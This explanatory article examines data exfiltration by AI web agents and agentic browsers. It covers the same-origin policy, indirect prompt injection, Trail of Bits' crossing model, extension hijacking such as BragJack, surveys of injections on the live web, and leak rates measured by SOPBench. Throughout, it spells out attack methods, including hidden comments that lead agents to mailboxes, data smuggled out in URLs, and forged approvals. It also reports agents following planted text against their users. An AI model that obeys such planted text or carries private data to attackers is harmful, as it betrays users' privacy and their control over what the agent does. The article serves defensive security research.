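# How AI agents leak data from web applications: threat models and defences

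## What a web agent can see and do, and why it can leak data

A web agent is a language model that reads web content and acts on it through tools such as clicking, typing, fetching pages or calling an application's functions. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through the pages it requires. Since 2025 several companies have released web browsers with such agents built in, known as agentic browsers, including Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Google's Chrome with Gemini. Google's Berschadski (2026) gives examples from office work in *Future Mode Part 2*. One agent scans public profiles for a recruiter and creates candidate files in the company's hiring system. Another logs in to several billing sites and reconciles the invoices.

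Jobs like these require the agent to use the employee's accounts. It can read whatever the employee can read, and it writes to other sites during the same task. Data exfiltration, the movement of private data to a party not authorised to receive it, requires little more than this ability to read and write. An attacker can cause it by planting text where the agent will read it, and the agent can also put data in the wrong place without an attacker.

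### The loop and the context

A browser agent runs in a loop. At each step, according to Hossen's *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), the software around the model converts the current page into a form the model can process, the model returns one or more actions (go to an address, click, type, finish), and the software carries them out in the browser. The resulting page becomes the input to the next step. The user gives the task once, at the start. In ChatGPT Atlas, this happens in the user's own browser, where the agent clicks and types "just as you would", according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

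The model chooses each action based on its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the pages read so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Ordinary programs take in different kinds of input through separate interfaces. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that an agent keeps them all in a single memory, separated only by textual markers. They class the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, yet the agent uses both to choose its next action.

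Data from one site can also remain in the agent's interaction history after the agent moves to another, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. A card number from a checkout page may therefore still be available when the agent fills in a form elsewhere.

How much web content enters an agent's context depends on the product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. All seven gave the agent pages as the signed-in user would see them, including parts the user had not scrolled to. Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read hidden page elements, so a user cannot tell whether a page is safe for these agents by looking at it. Firefox was the most restrictive. Its assistant received only the text that the browser passed on when the user pressed a summary button.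 Because the tests recorded how each agent responded to requests, they could not always distinguish a technical limit from a refusal by the model, which a better-worded request might overcome.

### Three settings

The agent in the browser has the widest reach, since any site the user can open is in principle open to it.

An assistant inside one application, such as a mail program, a document editor or a search tool, sees less of the web, but it is still not safe, because an application full of private data also takes in text from strangers. Anyone can send an email, which is why Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls an inbox "a perfect source of untrusted content". In January 2026, Willison noted a flaw of this kind in the mail program Superhuman. When a user asked its assistant to summarise recent mail, instructions planted in one message made the assistant submit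 the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal and medical, to a form the attacker controlled. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

In the third setting, the agent calls tools that sites and services offer to it, without going through pages made for people. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside services. A proposed browser interface called WebMCP would let any website offer its functions to agents as tools. Combining tools creates a risk, because a user may install one that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, and neither supplier controls the combination. A single tool can also create this risk. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, through which an agent could read public bug reports that anyone can file, look into the user's private code repositories, and publish proposed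 changes containing what it found.

### Origins, cookies and the same-origin policy

Browsers had to deal with hostile pages long before agents existed, and the protection they developed is based on origins. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. For example, http://www.example.com/a and http://www.example.com/b have the same origin. Changing http to https, dropping the "www", or adding a port number such as 8080 would make it a different origin.

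The separation matters because of how people stay signed in. When a user logs in, the site stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser, which sends it back with later requests. The site treats any request with a valid cookie as coming from the user, and this continuing signed-in state is called a session. Without the separation, a script on a malicious page could use the cookie to fetch the user's bank page and read the balance.

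The same-origin policy prevents a script from reading page data that belongs to a different origin. The browser labels each running script and each piece of page data with an origin, and blocks a script's request for data if the two origins differ. The policy applies only to scripts. A person who copies an account number from the bank's page and pastes it into a form on another site does not violate it, because the browser treats the transfer as authorised by the person.

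An agent moves data automatically, as a script does, but it works through the interface meant for the person, so the browser's check on scripts doesn't apply. It can read a page on one origin and act on another in its next step, which is why Hossen describes it as a channel between origins that the browser otherwise keeps apart. The receiving site can't readily block the agent's request either, because it comes from the site's own form with the user's cookie and looks like any other request from that user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that where an agent has this kind of access, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to hostile instructions.

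### Indirect prompt injection

That resistance is the weak point. Indirect prompt injection is text planted in content the agent reads, which the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Most earlier work on manipulating language models had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that when an application retrieves outside material and gives it to a model, the line between data and instructions blurs, and someone with no access to the application can steer it by writing something it is likely to retrieve. They showed that text hidden from the reader on a web page could influence the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser when it read that page. They also anticipated the mail case, describing assistants that would read an email containing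 instructions, gather personal data and send it on.

Older software has a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless application runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by telling the database in advance which part is the command and which part is data, so that nothing in the data can run. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes an instruction from a passage to summarise. Developers can mark the untrusted passages, or train the model to give priority to its user. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but don't rule them out. David C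 concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", after an older problem in computer security. The original example, which Hossen retells, was a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. Callers could choose the name of the output file, so a caller without permission to write to the billing file could have the compiler overwrite it by giving that file's name. A web agent is in the same position when it uses the authority of the user's session to act on a target chosen by a stranger's page.

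Hossen's experiments suggest that a short, ordinary-looking note can be enough to make an agent take an unauthorised action. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. The page contained a two-sentence note, written like a routine workflow reminder, that led to a consent screen where an outside application was requesting access to the account. In the other, the note supplied an address that would receive the account's future billing events. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, and in none of 92 runs with a harmless note instead. The attack note did not tell the model to disregard its task. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. When Hossen added an explicit rule that only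 the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5. With the same rule, only 1 in 10 succeeded on a differently worded version of the pages where the markup labelled the parties, so the rule's protection depended heavily on how the pages were presented. The results measure how readily these agents comply on test sites that Hossen built and that asked for no extra confirmation. A live service with a second check might well stop some of the same attempts.

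### The lethal trifecta

If the model cannot reliably refuse, it makes sense to look at what it can do. Willison, a software developer who had earlier coined the term "prompt injection", gave the most widely used account in June 2025, calling it the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three will not always leak data, because the model may sometimes ignore the planted text, but nothing else prevents a leak.

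If an agent has no access to private data, an attack has nothing to collect. The agent may still obey the page and send its request, but the request will contain nothing the attacker wants. However, private data includes what is in the chat session. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks that took material from the session without needing to open any of the user's accounts.

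If an agent read no untrusted content, no attacker could reach its model. This is hard to arrange for an agent whose purpose is to read the web, and it would not prevent accidental leaks. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a page that displays a second site inside a frame. The user asks the agent to summarise the page and type the summary into a text box there. The agent includes the contents of the frame, so data from one site ends up on the other even though everyone acted in good faith.

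An agent that cannot communicate outward can still read private data, and even be misled about what to do with it, but the attacker learns nothing. Other harms remain possible without an outward channel. Trail of Bits, for example, used planted text to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. To prevent theft, Willison considers outward communication generally the easiest of the three to remove, but many things count as communication, including sending a request to another program's interface, loading an image, and showing a link that the user then clicks. Hossen's consent screen may also count, because an agent that approves an outsider's access sends no data itself but lets the outsider fetch it later.

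### One request from start to finish

Suppose Ines uses an agentic browser and has signed in to her webmail. She opens a long forum thread about flats to rent and asks the agent for a summary. The browser puts the text of the thread in the model's context, including a comment in which a stranger claims that looking in the reader's mailbox is part of the task.

The agent next opens the webmail site. The browser attaches Ines's cookie, the site returns her inbox, and the model's context now contains a message confirming a hospital appointment on 14 March. The agent then opens an address on a server the stranger runs, with the date and the name of the clinic written into the address. The server returns an ordinary page and logs the requested address, so the stranger now has both details. The agent then returns to the thread and writes an accurate summary. Ines has no reason to suspect anything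 unless she was watching the tabs.

A real attack of this kind predates the example. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, demonstrates it against Perplexity's Comet. Brave, a competing browser company, published the paper in August 2025. The user asked for a summary of a Reddit post, and a comment hidden behind a spoiler tag led the agent to the user's Gmail, where it read a one-time login code. It then posted the code and the user's email address as a reply in the thread. Perplexity issued a first fix within two days of Brave reporting the flaw. Brave found that fix incomplete and judged a later one sufficient, but after publication it found that the problem was still not fully solved.

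In Ines's case, the first chance to intervene is when the thread reaches the browser. Input filtering tries to detect, mark or remove hostile instructions before the model acts on them. Chrome filters input with a classifier that runs on every page its agent sees, but Parker (2025) accepts in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that it will not flag everything.

Permissions apply when the agent requests access to the mailbox, which it does not need to summarize a forum thread. In Chrome's design, a separate component shielded from web content decides which origins are relevant to the task and whether the agent may only read them or also click and type there. Trail of Bits proposes a blunter measure, which is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. The webmail site would then have returned a login page, but so would the billing sites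 in Berschadski's example, and the employee would have to sign in to each of them again. A milder alternative is for the browser to ask Ines for confirmation before it opens her mail.

Once the appointment is in the context, information-flow control can still keep it from leaking. It labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may receive it, then allows or blocks actions according to those labels. If a label restricted the date to Ines's webmail, the system would block the agent from sending it to the stranger's server, even if the model judged that it had a good reason to send it.

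The last chance to stop the leak is when the agent makes the request. An output-side control is a check, outside the model, on what the agent displays, requests, types or sends. Chrome uses a second model to compare each proposed action with the user's goal. It also restricts the addresses that the agent's model composes to known public ones, which would rule out an address containing Ines's appointment. If the agent had used that address for an image in its summary, the part of the application that displays the answer would have to check it, because the browser could send the request as soon as the image loaded.

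## Attackers, entry points and the boundaries that data crosses

Ines's hospital appointment crossed two boundaries, from her mailbox into the agent's context and from there to the stranger's server. In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a general model of such crossings, based on its tests of several agentic browsers. The firm did not name the browsers because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers can't tell which attacks worked on which browser, or whether the vendors have fixed anything since.

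### Four zones and four crossings

The threat model has four trust zones. The chat context is the part of the agent that runs on the user's side: the conversation history, its stored state and the loop that calls the language model. Third-party servers are the provider's machines, where the language model usually runs. Each website the user deals with is a browsing origin with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's sites and files.

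An agent's tools move data between these zones, and Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes:

- INJECTION brings untrusted material from the external network into the chat context, for example when the agent fetches a web page or opens an attached PDF.
- CTX_IN ("context in") brings private data from a browsing origin into the chat context, as when the agent reads the user's mail or browsing history.
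- REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") runs the other way. The agent uses something in its context to change the user's state in the browser, such as by logging the user in to a site.
- CTX_OUT ("context out") puts data from the context into a request to the external network, where an attacker can see it. Tools that only click on or edit a page belong here too, because they can trigger requests indirectly.

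CTX_IN matters even without an attacker. If another company runs the model, whatever the agent reads in the user's accounts also goes to that company's servers. The user no longer controls that data, though whether this counts as exfiltration depends on what they agreed to.

### What each combination leaks

The crossings do most damage in combination.

| Crossings | What the attacker achieves | What Trail of Bits demonstrated |
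|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | A false answer | The agent recommended a company that does not exist |
| INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Theft of chat content, or of data on the page the user asked about | The agent sent out the user's name; it sent out Instagram contacts and messages |
| INJECTION, CTX_IN, CTX_OUT | Theft of data from another site | The agent read a name on a signed-in service and sent it out; it gave away the user's city |
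| INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | A change to the user's session or history | The agent logged the user in to the attacker's account; it filled the browsing history with unwanted sites |

To steal chat content, the attacker gets the agent to open a URL that contains a detail from the session. Restricting the agent to approved domains did not reliably prevent this. In one test, the agent looked up a non-existent subdomain of an approved site, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. No page came back, but anyone able to observe unencrypted lookups on the network could read the name. In another test, the agent ran a Google search that combined the data with very rare words. An attacker can monitor searches for those words through the search statistics Google gives to site owners.

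The theft from another site relied on the user's cookies, as in Ines's case. To leak the user's location, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, which didn't require opening an account. Google personalises such results, so the city that came up most often was probably the user's own.

The Instagram attack began with a direct message to the victim. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent followed the instructions in the attacker's message and collected contact names or pieces of other conversations. Trail of Bits does not list CTX_IN for this attack, presumably because the user's request had brought the messages into the context. The agent could send the data to an outside server, or reply in the Instagram chat if it had a tool for using the page. That reply never leaves Instagram's origin, so defences that only keep origins apart would allow it,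 including the origin rule that Trail of Bits proposes. The same attack could work on any site that shows one user's text to another, such as Slack, LinkedIn, GitHub or Wikipedia.

The login attack leaks data less directly. Some services email their users a "magic link", an address that logs in whoever opens it. The attacker places a link for their own account on a web page, and an agent asked to summarise the page opens the link. The user is now signed in to the attacker's account without knowing it, and the attacker can see anything they enter there. Trail of Bits demonstrated the silent login, but any loss of data would depend on what the user did next.

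Trail of Bits adds that many agentic browsers are built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, but are weeks or months behind on its security patches. An attacker could therefore use an injection to lead the agent to a page that exploits the browser itself.

### How far the comparison with older web attacks holds

Trail of Bits compares these attacks with two old problems in web security. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets their own script to run inside a trusted site's page, usually because the site inserts outside text into the page without marking it as data. The script may arrive in a link (reflected XSS), or the site may store it and serve it to later visitors (persistent XSS). Trail of Bits likens the false answers and the chat leak to reflected XSS, and the Instagram message to persistent XSS.

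In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site. That site carries out the request because it arrives with the visitor's cookie. Trail of Bits calls the theft of data from a signed-in service "functionally identical" to CSRF, since in both cases the attacker uses the victim's session on another site.

A request forged through an agent is worse in one respect than one forged by a web page, because the agent can read the reply and pass it on. The same-origin policy normally prevents a page's script from reading the reply. The usual defence against XSS also fails for agents. It converts the few characters that would start a script into harmless ones, but an instruction to an agent can be written as an ordinary sentence, which has no such characters.

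Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. They group prompt injection with XSS, SQL injection and command injection because in each, outside input becomes an instruction. The catalogue also has a separate entry for the language-model version of this flaw. Singh and colleagues note that earlier surveys of web security generally assumed deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries, neither of which a language model provides. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding where protection is missing than for working out how to add it.

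### Attackers by what they control

INJECTION covers attackers with very different powers. An attacker who owns a site can change anything on it. *LoginTrap* (2026) sorts earlier attacks on web agents partly by the form of the hostile content. Some attacks put it in the text and markup that the agent parses, and others put it in elements the agent sees on the rendered page, such as pop-ups, banners and advertisements. A site owner can use all of these. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting injections, also includes owners who alter a page's pixel values to influence agents that work from images.

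The browser security company LayerX tested an attack of this kind, called BioShocking, in which an attacker uses a web page to convince the agent that its normal rules no longer apply. The Hacker News (2026) reports that LayerX notified vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic's fix for its Claude extension failed. Three smaller vendors did not reply.

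Other attackers, such as commenters, reviewers, sellers and people who send messages, can only post on someone else's site. They have less control over the page, but they don't have to attract anyone to a site of their own. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs used ordinary content of this kind to take over five agentic browsers, including Gemini in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas. According to Notebookcheck, an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

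Some designs for safer agents account only for attackers who post on other people's sites. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) treats website owners as trusted because attacking their own users would damage their reputation. This is reasonable for a large shop or a bank, but much less so for a page set up for an attack, like the one Trail of Bits used for its magic link.

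A page can also contain material from companies that neither the user nor the site's operator knows in advance. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) considers an attacker who controls some third-party content on a page, such as an advertisement, a script or an embedded frame. The attacker may control as little as a promotional note displayed by an honest company's script. The planted text can direct the agent to someone else's element, such as the site's own payment form, or lure it to one of the attacker's own. Origins only partly separate these parties. A frame from another site keeps its own origin, but a third-party script included directly in a page runs with that page's origin, and anything it writes there also has that origin.

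A link can carry the attack by itself. Some assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so an attacker can write a question into a link that submits it when opened. LayerX used such a link against Comet and showed that one click could be enough to steal data. A related attack, HashJack, puts the instructions after the # sign in the address of an ordinary site. The browser does not send that part to the site, so the site's operator can neither see nor filter it, but an assistant that receives the full address will read it. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* quotes researchers at Cato Networks, who describe HashJack as the first known indirect injection that can use any legitimate website.

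Attackers can also reach an agent through its tools. A model chooses tools by reading the descriptions that their suppliers write, so a hostile supplier can place instructions in the context before the agent opens any page. A legitimate tool can also return text that an attacker wrote. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists API responses and database records alongside web pages, emails and documents as places where an attacker might put such text.

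Finally, the attacker may have supplied the model. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained models to send out stored user data when a conversation mentions certain ordinary subjects, so there is no hostile input to filter.

### Browser extensions

An extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker, that the user adds to the browser. Extensions can change web pages, but they should not be able to control the browser itself. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed BragJack, a technique that could let one extension take over the AI features of five products: Gemini Live in Chrome, Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

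The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains the flaw. Each assistant's model runs on the company's servers, but a component in the browser can take actions such as viewing the screen or acting on pages. This component accepts commands from one trusted web page, which for Comet is perplexity.ai. An extension can't command the component directly, but it can change web pages, including the trusted one. Weizman's extension needed two common permissions, one to modify pages and one to alter network traffic. It used them to insert its own code into the trusted page and issue commands that appeared to come from the vendor.

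Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this "Prompt Forcing" from ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a page and the model may not treat it as an instruction. The extension submits complete instructions through the channel that the agent is built to take instructions from, so training the model to ignore instructions in web pages would not help. In one demonstration the agent summarised the user's emails and sent them out.

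The extension could direct the agent in every product except Chrome, where it could instead read local files, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone. Comet was the worst affected, since the extension could direct the agent, read files and obtain the browsing history. Google had already fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The findings for the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account. All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and each required the user to have installed the malicious extension.

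Other researchers have found simpler ways to attack Claude's browser extension. In May 2026, CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension* reported that any other extension could hijack it. In July, the security firm Manifold showed that Claude's extension waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks but did not check that the click came from a person. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how another extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. This happened silently if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

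Asking the user for approval may not help against a malicious browser extension. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), researchers showed in November that an extension could use Claude Dispatch to approve prompts itself and then run code on the user's computer through Claude's desktop program.

### Planted text on the live web

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, using pages and accounts they controlled. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for prompt injections planted by other people. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts.

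The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, most of them variations on a few patterns such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. Tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, handling near-identical ones in groups. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, they confirmed 12,075 as real injections, on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million) and 285 hosts. Further cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

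Khodayari and colleagues then sorted the injections by purpose. Some have more than one, so the counts below add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect the site's data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
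| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Fewer than one injection in a thousand was an attempt to steal data. Of these 13 attempts, nine were requests for the model to reveal its developer's instructions, and four were requests for secrets. The largest group of injections consisted mostly of requests for random or useless output, and seems to have been directed at programs that copy content from websites.

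Site operators had planted 81 per cent of the injections found in Common Crawl. Another 18 per cent were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements, and only 2 per cent were in comments and similar posts. Operators therefore already write instructions for agents, and in places where people won't notice them. This is almost the reverse of the threat model in which operators are trusted and commenters are the danger, but it doesn't refute that model, since most operators seem to want to deter or sabotage scrapers, not rob their own visitors. About 87 per cent of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and which an agent would encounter only if its software passed them to the model.

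Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these texts by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest, at 8 per cent, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the markup showing that a passage was hidden. Closed-source models complied in 5 of 800 runs. In six cases a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

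The search could find only known, mainly English phrases. It did not cover pages behind a login or text inside images, and it would miss a site that shows hostile text only to AI agents. It would probably have missed notes like Hossen's, since they contained no demand to ignore the task. The figures therefore give a minimum for one crude type of injection and are little help in estimating how common the more persuasive type is.

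Brunner, Liu and Pande described a similar search by Google in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). They also used Common Crawl, matched known phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of each passage and reviewed the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few injections aimed to steal data, but these were unsophisticated, and the example they gave was a site author's experiment. They saw no significant use of the advanced exfiltration methods that security researchers published in 2025.

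Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. This category includes attempts to destroy files as well as to steal data. The post gives no counts, so the rise could reflect a fairly small number of pages. The search left out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples from live pages in the same week.

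Neither Khodayari and colleagues nor Google document a case in which an agent followed a planted instruction and gave up a user's data. The evidence of theft by browser extensions, which don't need a model to follow planted instructions, is firmer. G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) describes extensions that pose as helpers for AI tools and steal users' conversations and personal data. It cites an estimate that AI-related Chrome extensions had 115 million users in March 2026, though that figure includes legitimate extensions.

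### Measuring whether an injection succeeds, or assuming that it does

The measured success rate of injections depends heavily on the test. It was 1.6 per cent for texts from the live web in a summarising task, and 100 per cent for Hossen's notes in agents that could click. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats* cites two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, with rates above 60 per cent for leading models using several tools. These results are compatible because the texts, tasks and models all differed. Success rates are most useful for comparing two models or two defences on the same test.

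The definition of a successful attack also matters. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) argues that the harm depends on the agent's whole sequence of actions, not on any single output. A model that repeats a planted phrase in its summary has followed an instruction but may have leaked nothing. Conversely, a test that checked only the final summary would have passed Ines's agent.

A low measured success rate does not limit what an attacker can achieve, because attackers can rewrite a text until it works and reach many agents with one page. A comment that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed about 100 times if 10,000 agents read it. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated methods to search for effective wording, while defenders tested mainly against hand-written templates, which alone can make a defence look strong. *MUZZLE* (2026)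 tries to correct this with automated attacks that adapt to the agent under test. Only 4 of the 37 surveyed papers were about stealing data, while 30 were about making the agent do or say the wrong thing, so there is less direct evidence on leaks than the size of the literature suggests.

The alternative is to assume that the injection succeeds, as *What It Is, Not What It Says* does. Its attacker can make the agent follow any instruction in the content the agent reads. The surrounding software therefore blocks every step on a third-party element unless the user consents, whatever the model outputs. If the software enforces this rule correctly, better wording does not help the attacker, and the result doesn't have to be measured again for each new model.

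This assumption can't show how likely an attack is, or how much a given restriction reduces users' actual losses. It can also lead designers to block useful actions to prevent attacks that a good model would nearly always resist. Only tests on real tasks will show how much usefulness is lost.

A security guarantee covers only the attackers in its threat model. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a system that writes a program for the user's task before it sees any live page, so text planted on a page cannot influence how the program is written. The system treats comments and listings as hostile however the agent obtains them, but it trusts the site's operator, the code behind the site's functions and the company that provides the model. Its threat model therefore excludes malicious site owners and models with backdoors.

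## How an agent carries data from one site to another

Any attacker who wants to steal data from another site needs a way to carry it across. Browsers have blocked scripts from doing this since they introduced the same-origin policy in 1995, according to the University of Washington. Agentic browsers still enforce that policy on scripts, but the agent can carry data between sites despite it.

### Why the policy does not stop the agent

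When an agent reads a bank page, the text enters the model's context without the origin label that the browser had attached to it. The browser therefore has no label to compare when the agent types that text on another site.

Unlike a script, which reads data as it stands, an agent may also change the data on the way, for example by averaging a column of transactions or summarising an email in one line. The result still reveals private information but no longer matches any text on the source page, so a check for copied text would miss it.

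Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Applied literally, this would forbid much of what people want agents to do. Reconciling invoices from several billing sites, for example, requires carrying figures between origins. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang et al.) distinguishes transfers by whether the user authorised them. If a user asks the agent to send a shipping address from a shop's site to a friend on Discord, the user has authorised the transfer. If the agent sends the same address because of a comment an attacker planted, the transfer violates the policy. The agent types the same thing in both cases, so the browser can't tell them apart without knowing what the user asked for and where the text came from.

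### What seven browsers let their agents read

How much an agent can carry depends first on what the browser shows it. To find out what that includes, Roesner and Kohlbrenner built small test pages about the animals that a fictional Alice likes. The main page mentioned cats, and a page framed inside it mentioned horses. If the agent mentioned horses in its answer, it had read the frame. They counted a behaviour as present if it occurred once, and tried at least three times in fresh chats before recording it as absent.

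| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Reads hidden elements | Reads a masked password | Types on the page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | Only by switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if signed in | Yes |
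| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

None of these products applied the same-origin policy to frames. Each agent read either every frame, including those from other sites, or none, even those from the page's own site. The products also differed in how they handled tabs. Copilot could not see frames but read every open tab. Comet read other tabs from the same site but not from different sites, which was the only result that matched the policy.

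Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read the masked passwords, which appeared on screen as dots, so these agents must get information from the page's code as well as its appearance. Claude for Chrome can also run its own scripts in any page or frame, because it is an extension with access to all sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be especially cautious with it. They consider Brave, Edge and Firefox safer, though the agents in these browsers can do less.

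### The theft on ChatGPT Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner got Atlas in Agent Mode to move data in both directions between a page and a frame from a different origin. In one test, the attacker's page displayed a page from another site in a frame. When the user asked for a summary, text on the attacker's page led the agent to include the framed content and enter the summary into a form, which then submitted itself to the attacker. In the other test, the attacker controlled the frame and took content from the surrounding page.

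The second direction is more worrying because many sites show advertisements in frames. The University of Washington gives the example of an advertisement on a mail site that takes information from the user's emails. By contrast, a frame on an untrusted site seldom contains anything secret, since a bank can refuse to let other sites frame its pages and browsers often withhold cookies from framed pages.

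The agents in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could read content from one origin and type on another, so they met the same preconditions. This access would also let a hostile page forge actions, for example by having the agent submit a form on another site. In a demonstration with Claude for Chrome, instructions in a frame led the agent to ask for the user's confirmation and then run a script that changed the page containing the frame.

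In their basic test, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked each agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. Because the researchers did not search for strong injections, the experiment can't show whether those agents would also refuse stronger ones.

Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers. Perplexity declined the report, as did OpenAI, because it did not include a full end-to-end injection. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. OpenAI's objection is fair in that the Atlas tests do not show how often an ordinary user would lose data, but they do show that once the model complies, nothing else in the browser stops the transfer.

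### How often planted text succeeds

Wang and colleagues supplied the missing measurements in June 2026 with SOPBench, which tests for data that crosses origins. It pairs ten kinds of private source, such as a bank, a mailbox, a calendar and a pharmacy account, with five kinds of sink, for 50 combinations. The sinks imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic, so no real user's data was at risk.

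In each run, the agent completes a normal task on the source page that requires private information, then begins a normal task on the sink page, where planted text asks for that information. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data that the attacker wanted. Paraphrases and partial leaks don't count, so the rates understate how often the agent leaked private information. However, the researchers matched each planted request to the information the agent had just handled, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess what the user had been doing.

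The tests covered two older research agents (VisualWebArena and SeeAct), the open-source browser BrowserOS, and the commercial browsers Comet and Atlas. Testers had to operate the commercial browsers by hand, so they ran each combination only three times, compared with 100 times for the open-source agents. A single result from three runs is weak evidence. Atlas never leaked airline data to GitHub, for example, but an agent that leaks half the time would produce three clean runs one time in eight. Totals across combinations are more reliable.

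| Browser and model | X, Discord, GitHub and Reddit together | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 of 120 (53%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 of 120 (58%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 70 of 120 (58%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |

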